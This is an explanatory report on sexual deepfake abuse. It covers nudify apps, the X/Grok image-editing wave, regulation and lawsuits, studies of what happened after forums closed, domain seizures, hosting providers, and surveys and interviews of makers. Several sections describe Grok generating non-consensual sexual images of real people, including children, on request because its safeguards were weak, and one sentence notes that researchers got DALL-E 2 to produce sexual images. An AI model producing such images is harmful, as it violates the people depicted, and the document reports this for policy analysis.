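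The operator promoted the apps through tens of thousands of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, under false payer names. Hundreds of them contained AI-generated sexual images of children. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts, but similar advertisements were still appearing when the investigation ended. Apple removed 19 apps and said their developers had replaced the content after approval. Google had already removed most of the operator's apps from its own store.

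In September, 27 of the apps on Google Play had more than 350,000 downloads between them, though some people presumably downloaded them to make other images, such as pet portraits. The Tech Transparency Project found dozens of apps in the Apple and Google stores that could undress women or put them in bikinis. People had downloaded those apps 705 million times, but that total also includes everyone who used them for other purposes.

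Someone who wants a sexual deepfake no longer has to learn anything, contribute anything or win anyone's approval. Jenna Sherman, a campaigner at Ultraviolet, told shado that the sheer number of these tools "normalises this idea that it's okay" to sexualise someone else's picture. If she is right, advertisers now do some of the normalising that forum members used to do, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

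### What regulators and courts had done by late 2026

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X early in the year under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although it was built into the site. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open on 3 December. The €120 million fine that the EU imposed on X in late 2025 was for earlier breaches, which the company agreed to remedy in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

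Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put any AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images, so the ban should extend beyond nudify apps to chatbots like Grok.

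That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, and some of the sites may have added safeguards. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) notes the difficulty of verifying such safeguards from outside. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

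The United Kingdom opened its own investigation of X in January and passed laws against making sexual deepfakes. Platforms there now have 48 hours to remove such images, as they do in the United States under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. This deadline helps only after someone has made and posted an image, and on X images were posted as soon as they were made.

American states have mostly pursued individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and prohibited websites and apps from offering nudification.

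Lawsuits against xAI accuse it of omitting "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. In July xAI itself sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make such material. The suit, which puts the responsibility on the user, was the company's first of this kind, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

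The developers of face-swap software had offered the same defence, but they could not stop anyone from using code they had already published. Grok runs on computers that xAI controls, so the company could have checked each request and refused the abusive ones.

### The case that company choices explain the harm

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company's decisions before and after releasing a tool largely determine how people misuse it. They begin with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April but kept the model on its own computers. The company filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and checked the images the model produced. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual deepfakes of particular people.

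Stability AI's open model, Stable Diffusion, followed in August. The company had trained it on loosely filtered pictures from the web, including pornography, and users could switch off its safety filter. Versions of it became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

This comparison can't show how much the training data mattered, because one product was closed and the other open. The versions of Stable Diffusion are a better test, because all of them were open. Stability AI filtered out sexual pictures before training version 2, released in November 2022, and apparently stopped doing so for the successor it released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each version. They got at least 179,345 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and over 300,000 for the successor.

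That contrast exaggerates the effect of filtering. For every 100 non-sexual models that users had adapted from each version, there were 49 sexual ones for version 1 and 20 for version 2. The share of sexual models therefore fell by much less than the search results suggest. The same figures imply that version 2 had fewer than 1,000 non-sexual models, compared with some 75,000 for version 1, so hardly anyone used version 2 for any purpose. The counts also include every kind of sexual image, many of which don't show real people.

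Video generators seem to be following the same path. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open ones and found that a few accounted for most of the sexual use. Only one developer's technical report described tests for sexual content in any detail. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. With so little information, they could show that safeguards and misuse were correlated, but not exactly how much misuse each safeguard prevents.

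Kamachee and colleagues use research on piracy to answer the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that one careful company achieves little when people can download an unsafe model from another. When search engines removed links to pirated films and music, legal sales rose by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find copies. Makers of deepfakes may respond differently to obstacles than pirates do, but the South Korean arrests suggest that many are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra hour of work could well put them off.

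Ding and colleagues extend the explanation that focuses on companies by mapping eleven kinds of technology that help people make, spread, find, host or profit from sexual deepfakes. Deepfake communities are one of the eleven, and the others include training data, models, apps, search engines, advertising, app stores, hosting and payment services. In the Grok case, Musk's companies owned the model, the chatbot and the site where the images appeared, so one owner could have stopped the abuse at any of those three points.

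The map includes communities as one of eleven kinds of part, but it does not show how much each contributes to the harm. Ding and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study many of the connections. The map is more useful for explaining why partial measures fail. When X put the Grok account behind a paywall, for instance, people could still reach the model in other ways.

There is also direct evidence that xAI gave safety little attention. Vergnolle notes that internal documents reported by the Washington Post suggest only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. X refused to give Fontana and colleagues research data, so they collected public posts without its permission. An earlier audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues found that reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright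 complaints got similar pictures removed quickly, which reflects much the same priorities Reddit had shown in 2014.

### Why Grok and not the other chatbots?

Other companies' chatbots could also edit photographs at the time, and some had more users than Grok. WIRED found in 2025 that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. But nobody has reported anything like the Grok wave on either chatbot, and by July 2026 both were refusing plain requests to undress someone.

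This comparison is the reverse of the one between the two face-swap projects, which used the same technique but had different rules for their members. The chatbots drew their users from broadly the same public in the same months. Misogyny in the wider society presumably affected users of ChatGPT and Gemini too, so it can't explain why the abuse was so much more visible on Grok.

Weak safeguards are a likely reason, but Grok also answered in public, while ChatGPT and Gemini usually answer one person in private. A public reply gives jokers an audience, lets harassers reach the victim, and shows other users how to do the same. Researchers can also count images posted in public but not those made in private chats, so the gap between the chatbots may be smaller than it appears.

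People used the same model without an audience on Grok's own website and app, so comparing these with X could help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the public setting. If abusive requests were as common there as on X, the safeguards would matter most, but if they were much rarer, the public setting would deserve more of the blame. Only xAI has the records needed for this comparison, and it chose both the safeguards and the setting.

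### What remains of the community explanation

The Grok case shows that sexual deepfakes can be mass-produced without a forum. Members of r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes taught beginners, found source material and provided an audience. X and xAI supplied all three to people who had never shown an interest in the technology.

Enthusiast communities gave little warning that Grok would be widely misused. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues compared how often Reddit users mentioned various video generators in sexual and ordinary subreddits. Grok's share of the discussion was about half as large in the sexual subreddits as in the others, while the leading open model was more prominent in the sexual ones. A month later, X users were misusing Grok's image editor on a huge scale, and they didn't need those subreddits to do it.

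Communities can still influence what companies build. Stable Diffusion 2 failed partly because users complained that it was bad at generating sexual images and celebrities, and many went back to the older version. Stability AI then appears to have dropped the filtering that had made the model safer.

Civitai members may also have built some of what the nudify apps sell. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which hobbyists adapt open models and app makers put the results behind a simple website, so customers could be paying for the work of Civitai members without having heard of the site. Ding and colleagues point out that the apps rarely disclose which model they use, which makes it hard to say how common this is.

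Ease of use doesn't fully explain the abuse either. By February 2026, Grok's safeguards were still failing, and anyone who paid for X could easily have seen how to get a sexual deepfake from it. Yet in Fontana and colleagues' data, about 96% of the people who asked Grok for an image did not get a sexual deepfake.

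## After the bans: did closing communities reduce the abuse?

If online communities drive the making of sexual deepfakes, closing those communities should reduce it. Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025. Both times, people went on making and sharing sexual deepfakes elsewhere. It is much harder to tell whether they made fewer than they would have if the communities had stayed open.

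### After Reddit's ban

The 2018 ban on r/deepfakes worked well if judged by forum activity, but videos on the MrDeepFakes site still drew more than 1.5 billion views. In 2020 and 2021, the site's forum averaged about 9.5% of r/deepfakes' peak activity, according to Timmerman and colleagues, and its busiest month had only 953 posts.

Both figures can be true because posts come mostly from people who make deepfakes or want to learn how, while views come from the audience. A few hundred people supplied nearly all the videos. Each video had to be made only once and could then collect views for years. The average was about 35,000 views per video.

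The 9.5% also makes the ban look more effective than it was. FakeApp came out in January 2018 and the press took notice, so interest would probably have fallen from that month's peak even without the ban. Timmerman and colleagues also counted the threads where r/deepfakes members showed off their work, but not the separate video library on MrDeepFakes.

The ban probably turned away some beginners, because Reddit users could come across r/deepfakes by accident but had to go looking for MrDeepFakes. Many who found it came to see it as the only place left to learn how to make deepfakes. The forum's smaller size was little comfort to the women in the videos, since far more people could now watch them.

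### The law and the closure of 2025

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and the president signed it on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) explains that publishing a fake of an adult is a crime only if the image is not a matter of public concern and publishing it causes harm or is meant to. The Act bans only publishing, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private.

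The Act also lets the authorities seize property used in the crime, including a website's address. The 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove reported images took effect only in May 2026.

MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote. It announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The timing suggests that the provider was reacting to the Act, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) acknowledge in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that nobody has confirmed this. Cole (2026) writes in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the closure followed an investigation by CBC, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat. Bellingcat's article is dated 7 May, so its publication can't have caused the closure, but the reporters' earlier enquiries might have.

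### A forecast built from other forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied activity after the closure on three other sites where people share sexual deepfakes. They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in one section of a site without the closure by combining data from other sections that the closure should not have affected. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have been enough, because a site may be growing anyway.

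Suppose a forum has a deepfake section and two sections for ordinary pornography, X and Y. The invented figures below are posts per week.

| Week | Section X | Section Y | Half of X plus half of Y | Deepfake section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week before the event | 60 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| Second week before the event | 80 | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Week after the event | 80 | 160 | 120 | 150 |

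An equal blend of X and Y matches the deepfake section in both weeks before the event. Afterwards the blend predicts 120 posts, but the section gets 150, so the estimated effect of the event is 30 posts. The deepfake section's own rise of 40 posts overstates the effect because ten of them reflect growth across the whole forum.

The real calculation uses more sections and many more weeks, and a program chooses the weights that best match the period before the event. The researchers then repeat the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had targeted it. If many of those sections also differ greatly from their blends, the deepfake section's gap may be noise. If the deepfake section has the sharpest break of 27 sections, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a result as more than chance.

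The method assumes that, without the event, the deepfake section would have kept moving in step with its blend.

### Three sites after the closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro named 4chan but not the other two sites, to avoid sending them visitors. Site A is a large forum for sexual images, with a section for fakes of people who meet its criteria for being famous. Site B is an imageboard where uploaders label their posts. On 4chan, the researchers followed a board where people request sexual pictures. The data cover November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. The researchers counted contributors as new if they hadn't posted for two months, so some "new" contributors were returning members.

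| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
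| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Some of these gaps are large relative to normal activity. Site A's deepfake section averaged around 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so its gap is roughly half that average. The gap is about a third of the average on 4chan and about a ninth for Site B's AI posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, while overall activity clearly grew.

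Most of the rise probably came from people who had never uploaded to MrDeepFakes. Its members uploaded an average of about 145 videos a week up to November 2023. That rate was probably higher by 2025, but Site A alone gained 737 posts a week. Part of this difference may be because a post on Site A could be a single picture or a link, which takes less work than a new video, or because people were reposting old videos to preserve them.

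MrDeepFakes was also less dominant than its fame suggests. In under a year, 10,941 people posted in Site A's deepfake section, while 1,880 had ever uploaded to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Closing one famous community could remove only part of the activity, even if none of its members moved to another site.

Displacement explains the 4chan figures even less well. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, and 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Posters often described the women as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals. MrDeepFakes mostly showed celebrities and nominally allowed nobody else, so men who wanted fakes of women they knew lost little when it closed.

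The sample covers the whole study period, so it doesn't show whether such requests became more common after April. It also doesn't show what the replies were about, although the gap of 3,294.2 includes them. The data in *It Takes a Forum* begin after the closure, so they can't be used to answer either question.

On Site B, the "AI-generated" label covers any pornography made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like someone else, describes sexual deepfakes more closely, and posts with that label showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that uploaders may have started avoiding labels such as "Fakes" and "Celebrities". Either way, Site B is weak evidence that sexual deepfakes increased.

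### Could something else explain the rise?

The vote and the closure came too close together for the study to separate their effects. On the three sites, fear of prosecution would probably reduce posting, while the loss of a rival site would bring in new people. The Act may therefore have deterred some users while a larger influx hid the effect. Civitai also banned models of real people in late May, during the same period.

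On Site A, activity in the deepfake section began to diverge from its expected level in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When the researchers moved the start date back to that deadline, the average gap was 762.7 posts and 102.7 new contributors, and the change looked much sharper.

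They take this as a sign that the result is robust. The sharper break confirms that something changed in March, but not that either law caused it. Users had little reason to move to Site A because of an American bill while MrDeepFakes was still open. More likely, something else was already pushing up the number of posts.

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. The outage also affected the comparison boards, so the blend of those boards accounts for some of its effect, but only if all the boards recovered at a similar pace. People may have returned to the request board with a backlog of requests, but that would not explain growth that lasted for months.

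The 4chan comparison also had only ten usable boards, including the request board itself, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.1, however large the rise. The paper marks the result as significant because it reached that minimum, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

The growth of AI tools is a more serious problem. Better image generators make it easier to fill a deepfake section but do little for most of the comparison sections on Sites A and B, which contain ordinary photographs and videos. The deepfake section could therefore have outgrown its blend of comparison sections even if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The test on ordinary sections can't rule this out, because few of them depend on the same tools.

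Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that the main address of one well-known nudify service received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Some of those visitors may have come from MrDeepFakes, but its viewers had been watching celebrity videos, whereas a nudify service makes fake nude images from photos that users supply.

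Sections for AI pornography of invented people would make a better comparison. Their users depend on much the same tools, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover what they make. If deepfake sections grew faster than those sections after April 2025, the closure would be a much more likely cause.

The study is better evidence against a large deterrent effect than for displacement. If the law and the closure had frightened most people away, activity on these sites should have fallen, but it didn't. The study also didn't measure viewing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think engagement probably grew more than the number of contributors suggests, but some of the people who accounted for those 1.5 billion views may have stopped watching when MrDeepFakes closed.

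### What happened after other bans

Earlier studies of bans seem to disagree. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some that found less activity and toxicity on the site that imposed the ban, including Chandrasekharan et al. (2017), which assessed Reddit's 2015 bans by measuring hate speech. They cite others in which communities relocated, split up or shifted to places with weaker moderation, including Horta Ribeiro et al. (2021), which studied r/The_Donald and r/Incels after their members moved off Reddit.

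Both findings can be right, because one is about the site people left and the other is about the places they went. If hateful users leave Reddit, the remaining users benefit, even if those who left are just as hateful elsewhere. A woman in a sexual deepfake benefits much less when the people sharing it move, because the video can harm her wherever people watch it. The move helps her only if fewer people, or fewer people who know her, see the video. A ban on a deepfake forum therefore has to reduce the total abuse across all sites to count as a success.

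An American campaign against sex trafficking is a closer precedent for 2025. Two weeks after Congress passed the FOSTA and SESTA bills in 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the economists Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found that within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

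Many people who post deepfakes earn nothing from it, so they might be more likely to give up when a site closes than people who sell sex for a living, who have a strong reason to find another place to advertise. A staff member of MrDeepFakes had said that a federal ban would be a welcome excuse to quit. But unpaid posting on Site A and 4chan continued to grow, so if any posters gave up, they must have been few compared with those who joined.

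### Removal requests and seizures

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites they studied was removing images because of the Act. But their data end nearly eight months before the duty to remove images began in May 2026, so they could study only how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement.

The same sites also show how hard the duty will be to enforce. Site A seems to ignore every kind of removal request, and its records suggest that its infrastructure is linked to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. Site B appears more cooperative and keeps a list of over 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it says it won't host.

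The duty should work best on large companies that want to obey the law. But Harlan and Jo's white paper *Mapping the Burden* (2026) describes even these companies' reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for victims.

Authorities can seize a site's domain name, the address people type to reach it, without the owner's cooperation. They then redirect visitors to an official notice. The seizure doesn't delete the site's files, so an owner who still has them can put them up at another address.

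In June 2026 American authorities made the first such seizure under the Act. They took two domains used to publish hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. TechSpot reports that Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man they accused of being an administrator. French investigators identified about 200,000 user accounts and 14,000 people shown in the images.

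The site's operators used the number of victims as an excuse. In the site's terms, they told any celebrity who was upset to contact them, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was on it too. Members of MrDeepFakes had instead argued that the practice was harmless or artistic.

On 14 September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of twelve more domains under a court order. According to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), creators sold sexual deepfakes on the sites, which depicted about 1,200 people. The office called this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites, which is true by number of sites, but the June case involved nearly twelve times as many people.

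*Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg promised to watch for the sites' return at new addresses but would not say whether arrests or charges would follow. The June seizure seems more likely to last, since police in that case also arrested an alleged administrator. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two more sites, in a case that involved child sexual abuse material as well as intimate images published without consent.

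Courts have begun to punish individuals too. In September, the first person convicted under the Act received 15 years in prison. According to Cole, his devices held over 3,000 abusive images, some real and some made with AI. His crimes also included threats of violence against many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for posting a few celebrity fakes.

There is little evidence yet of what the seizures achieved. In an audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union, Shultz (2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*) found that 47 search results from one large site still appeared on Google more than a month after the authorities seized it. Anyone who clicked on one would presumably have reached the official seizure notice, but the result could still connect a politician's name with pornography.

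Shultz also found that politicians were no less exposed in countries with specific laws against deepfakes, and blames poor enforcement. That may be right, but people can run a site in one country for viewers in another, so a national law may do little to protect that country's own politicians. Countries where politicians had already become targets may also have been quicker to pass laws.

Some of the activity may be changing form as well as moving. Cole notes that slightly altered pictures of well-known women were spreading on X in the summer of 2026. They often showed a woman with a different body or in more revealing clothes than she had worn, but not fully nude. Some may be too mild for a law against intimate images to cover.

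### The companies that keep the sites online

Many sexual deepfake sites depend on the same few companies, which could act against the sites without waiting for a court. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale set out to identify those companies in "The Backbone of Abuse", published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2026. They used keyword searches and Google Alerts to collect 400 web addresses, then narrowed these to 88 sites that hosted sexual deepfakes (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*).

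Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that 38 of the 88 sites were devoted to deepfake abuse. The researchers estimated that most of the 38 held thousands of abusive files, and more than a quarter held tens of thousands. They did this work in February and March 2026, so dozens of dedicated sites were online about nine months after MrDeepFakes closed. Without a similar count from before the closure, we can't tell whether the number had risen or fallen. The researchers looked for recognisable celebrities to judge whether the pictures were fake, so they probably missed sites that show private individuals.

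Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, appeared most often. It accounted for 33 of the 43 hosting services that the researchers identified on the dedicated sites, and for 34 of the 39 services that connect a typed address to a site. Some of the hosting matches may be misleading, because Cloudflare can stand between visitors and the computer that stores the files. Google supplied security certificates to 31 of the 38 sites and provided half of the advertising services the researchers identified.

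Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the names of the sites. WordPress, whose software many of the sites use, replied that it provides open-source software and doesn't host them. Farid pointed out that a related business, WordPress.com, does host websites. Developers of face-swap programs have used a similar defence, but it is more convincing from WordPress, because most people use its software for ordinary websites and it has no special connection with deepfakes.

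Cloudflare did not respond to Cole. According to Novaknown, the company's report for the first half of 2025 lists no voluntary terminations of domains, but 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material. So Cloudflare can cut off customers when it considers the material serious enough.

The closure of MrDeepFakes is the best evidence that pressure on service providers can work against a single site, since by its own account it closed because it lost one provider. A site can easily replace some services, such as an email account, but evidently not all of them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that this pressure would reduce the activity overall, because other sites have adapted by switching to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous companies.

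Their doubts apply more to makers than to viewers. Makers who lose a site may have customers or a reputation to rebuild, and so a reason to look for another site, but most viewers have much less reason to make the effort. Morgan and colleagues found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites in the first two pages of Google results, although some of their searches included a site's name or full address, so a casual search might have found fewer. Pushing these sites out of search results could therefore shrink the audience even if every maker carried on.

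## What makers and the public think: interviews, surveys and experiments

Most of the evidence about how makers of sexual deepfakes think comes from what they wrote to one another on forums. This evidence leaves out anyone who made a fake on a phone and sent it only to friends. It also can't show whether forum members were unusual, because it includes nobody to compare them with. Surveys and interviews help with both problems.

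### How many people make them

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on the newest large survey, which covers 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these adults, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake since turning 18. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US.

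If the 3.2% figure is accurate, more than ten million adults in those three countries have done this. By late 2023, fewer than 2,000 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes. Even if nine in ten of the "yes" answers in the survey were untrue, the active members of well-known forums would be a small minority of those who have done this.

The exact rate is doubtful, because when a behaviour is rare, a few careless or joking answers can make up much of the total. It also can't be used to show a trend. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reported a rate of 1.8% among 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, but it counted only videos, and most of the countries were different.

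Survey and forum data differ on who is targeted. On MrDeepFakes, about 95% of the people depicted were women. In the newer survey, people who had shared fakes more often said the person depicted was a man (56%) than a woman (41%). In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake video of them. False answers could explain some of the difference. People can also report only the fakes they know about, and a woman may never find out that a stranger has used her picture, whereas a man will probably see a fake his friends made as a joke.

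Makers in the newer survey most often said they had wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Showing off requires an audience, but that audience can be a few friends. People who shared fakes most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Fewer respondents, 22% of makers and 26% of sharers, said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation. The most common targets were current and former sexual partners.

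Viewing sexual deepfakes is much more common than making them. In the newer survey, 29% of men and 8% of women had deliberately looked at them, usually out of curiosity. Men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, while women were more likely to feel sympathy for the person shown or disgust with the maker.

### People condemn makers more than viewers

Umbach and colleagues also asked which acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). In all ten countries, people were most lenient about viewing deepfakes. Sharing a fake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a fake of them, but the gap between sharing real and fake images was only 0.27. Very few people agreed that a person shouldn't be upset about being in a deepfake, with average agreement below 2 on a scale from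 1 to 7 in every country.

For *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had secretly made an AI video of them. The researchers varied whether the maker was a partner or a stranger, whether the video showed the participant performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and whether the maker wanted to cause harm, entertain or get sexual pleasure. Each participant judged three of the 18 combinations.

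Most people found the sexual videos unacceptable. Even in the scenario they judged least harshly, where a partner made the video for their own pleasure, 82% called it unacceptable. They judged sharing more harshly, but were much less sure about searching for such a video. When the maker was a partner, 139 of 153 people said it was totally unacceptable to reshare a sexual image, fake or real, without consent, while only 45 of 154 said the same about searching for one.

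Brigham and colleagues suspect that this tolerance helps keep sexual deepfakes common. They borrow the media scholar Charles Ess's idea of "distributed responsibility", in which people feel little personal blame for something that an anonymous crowd does together. Ess's example is someone who would never steal an album from a shop but downloads one illegally. The explanation is plausible and fits the large audience of MrDeepFakes, but the survey measured only attitudes, so it cannot show that people who tolerate searching for sexual deepfakes do more of it.

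Members of MrDeepFakes used some arguments that the general public also accepts. One American said that a fake made by a partner would be fine "as long as it doesn't get shared", and a few, mostly men, would take one as a compliment. But the Americans were judging only videos of themselves. Makers seem to rank these acts largely as the public does, with sharing worse than private use and fraud worse than either, but they seem far more willing to excuse their own behavior.

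### Does it matter who is depicted?

MrDeepFakes nominally allowed only celebrities, as if fame made the practice more acceptable. Experiments give mixed support to the idea that the public agrees.

In 2022, Fido, Rao and Harper published two studies, with 290 and 364 participants, in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*. In the first, they gave each participant one of four versions of a story in which someone makes and shares a fake of a person who had not wanted a physical relationship (PsyPost, 2022). The victim was either a man or a woman, and either famous or not. Across the two studies, participants were more lenient when the victim was a celebrity or a man, and when the maker kept the image for private use.

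Umbach and colleagues expected the same result for celebrities but found almost no difference (about 0.03 points on their scale). The studies' designs may explain the disagreement. Everyone in the ten-country survey rated the celebrity and the ordinary person in the same list, and people who see both cases together may feel they ought to treat them alike. Someone who reads only about a celebrity isn't prompted to compare the two. Members of a celebrity forum are in much the same position, since they seldom have to compare an actress with a neighbour.

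For *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 2,000 adults in the US, the UK and Australia sexual deepfakes that differed only in the person's gender (man or woman) and race (Black, East Asian or white). In all three countries, participants thought the women were harmed more than the men. Male participants were more likely to play down the harm and excuse the maker, according to Psychology Today's *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*, and in the US people saw less harm when the victim was a Black woman. These judgements may encourage a man who makes a fake of a male friend to see it as a harmless joke.

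Most such experiments cover only the person whose face appears in the deepfake. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* compared that person with the one whose body the maker uses, usually a sex worker. Its 321 participants thought the act was equally criminal in both cases.

### Ten makers in Australia

Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten people who had made sexual deepfakes and fifteen victims. A recruitment company found the participants among Australians who had agreed to take part in research, and the interviews took place over an audio link in June 2024. Eight of the makers were men, and their average age was nearly 37. All ten had shared what they made, so the interviews don't cover people who keep their fakes to themselves.

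Several makers said they were curious about the technology, especially those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One spoke of the "buzz" of finding that they could create such an image. Some had simply searched for a website and uploaded a picture. But curiosity was rarely anyone's only reason, and it would not explain sending the images to others.

The makers who wanted to hurt someone targeted former partners. One man, whom the researchers call Eugene, put fakes of his ex-boyfriend on three dating apps because the ex had cheated on him and "deserved this". Another, Jesse, sent fakes of a female employee to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace after she ended their relationship. Her adult daughter was in one of the groups. Victims described men who had acted in a similar way after a woman turned them down. Four victims said someone they met online had threatened to share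 fakes of them unless they paid. None of the makers admitted to doing this for money.

Many of the stories involved friends. Luca made fakes of male friends for their stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris made one of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". These cases support the idea that jokes among men explain the number of male targets in the surveys, though the jokes depended on treating gay sex as humiliating.

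Louis had shared both real and fake sexual pictures of women. His friends praised him for the real ones because they proved that he had slept with someone. When he sent a fake, they were "in awe" and asked how he had done it. Makers can therefore get this second kind of praise from friends who know nothing about the software, as well as from forums for enthusiasts like r/deepfakes.

Only one of the stories that Flynn and colleagues tell in detail centres on an online community. Deon belonged to a male group in which up to 20 people edited pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her paid account without her consent. A couple of members raised concerns, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had put pictures of herself online. Deon said he "subscribed to the mentality". This is the clearest example in the interviews of a group deciding what its members may do. It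 is less clear that the group changed Deon's mind, because he still defended the reasoning as his own.

### How makers excuse themselves

Flynn and colleagues analysed the makers' excuses using a theory that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza published in 1957. According to the theory, people who break a rule they broadly accept protect their self-image in five ways: they deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, blame the victim, attack their critics or appeal to a higher loyalty.

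The makers used nearly all of these. Some blamed the tools for being so easy to use. Malik agreed that a fake could compromise some people but said that in his case "it was fine". Eugene and Deon blamed the person in the picture. Others said they did it to fit in with their friends, which the researchers count as a higher loyalty. A few thought that calling their behaviour abuse was oversensitive.

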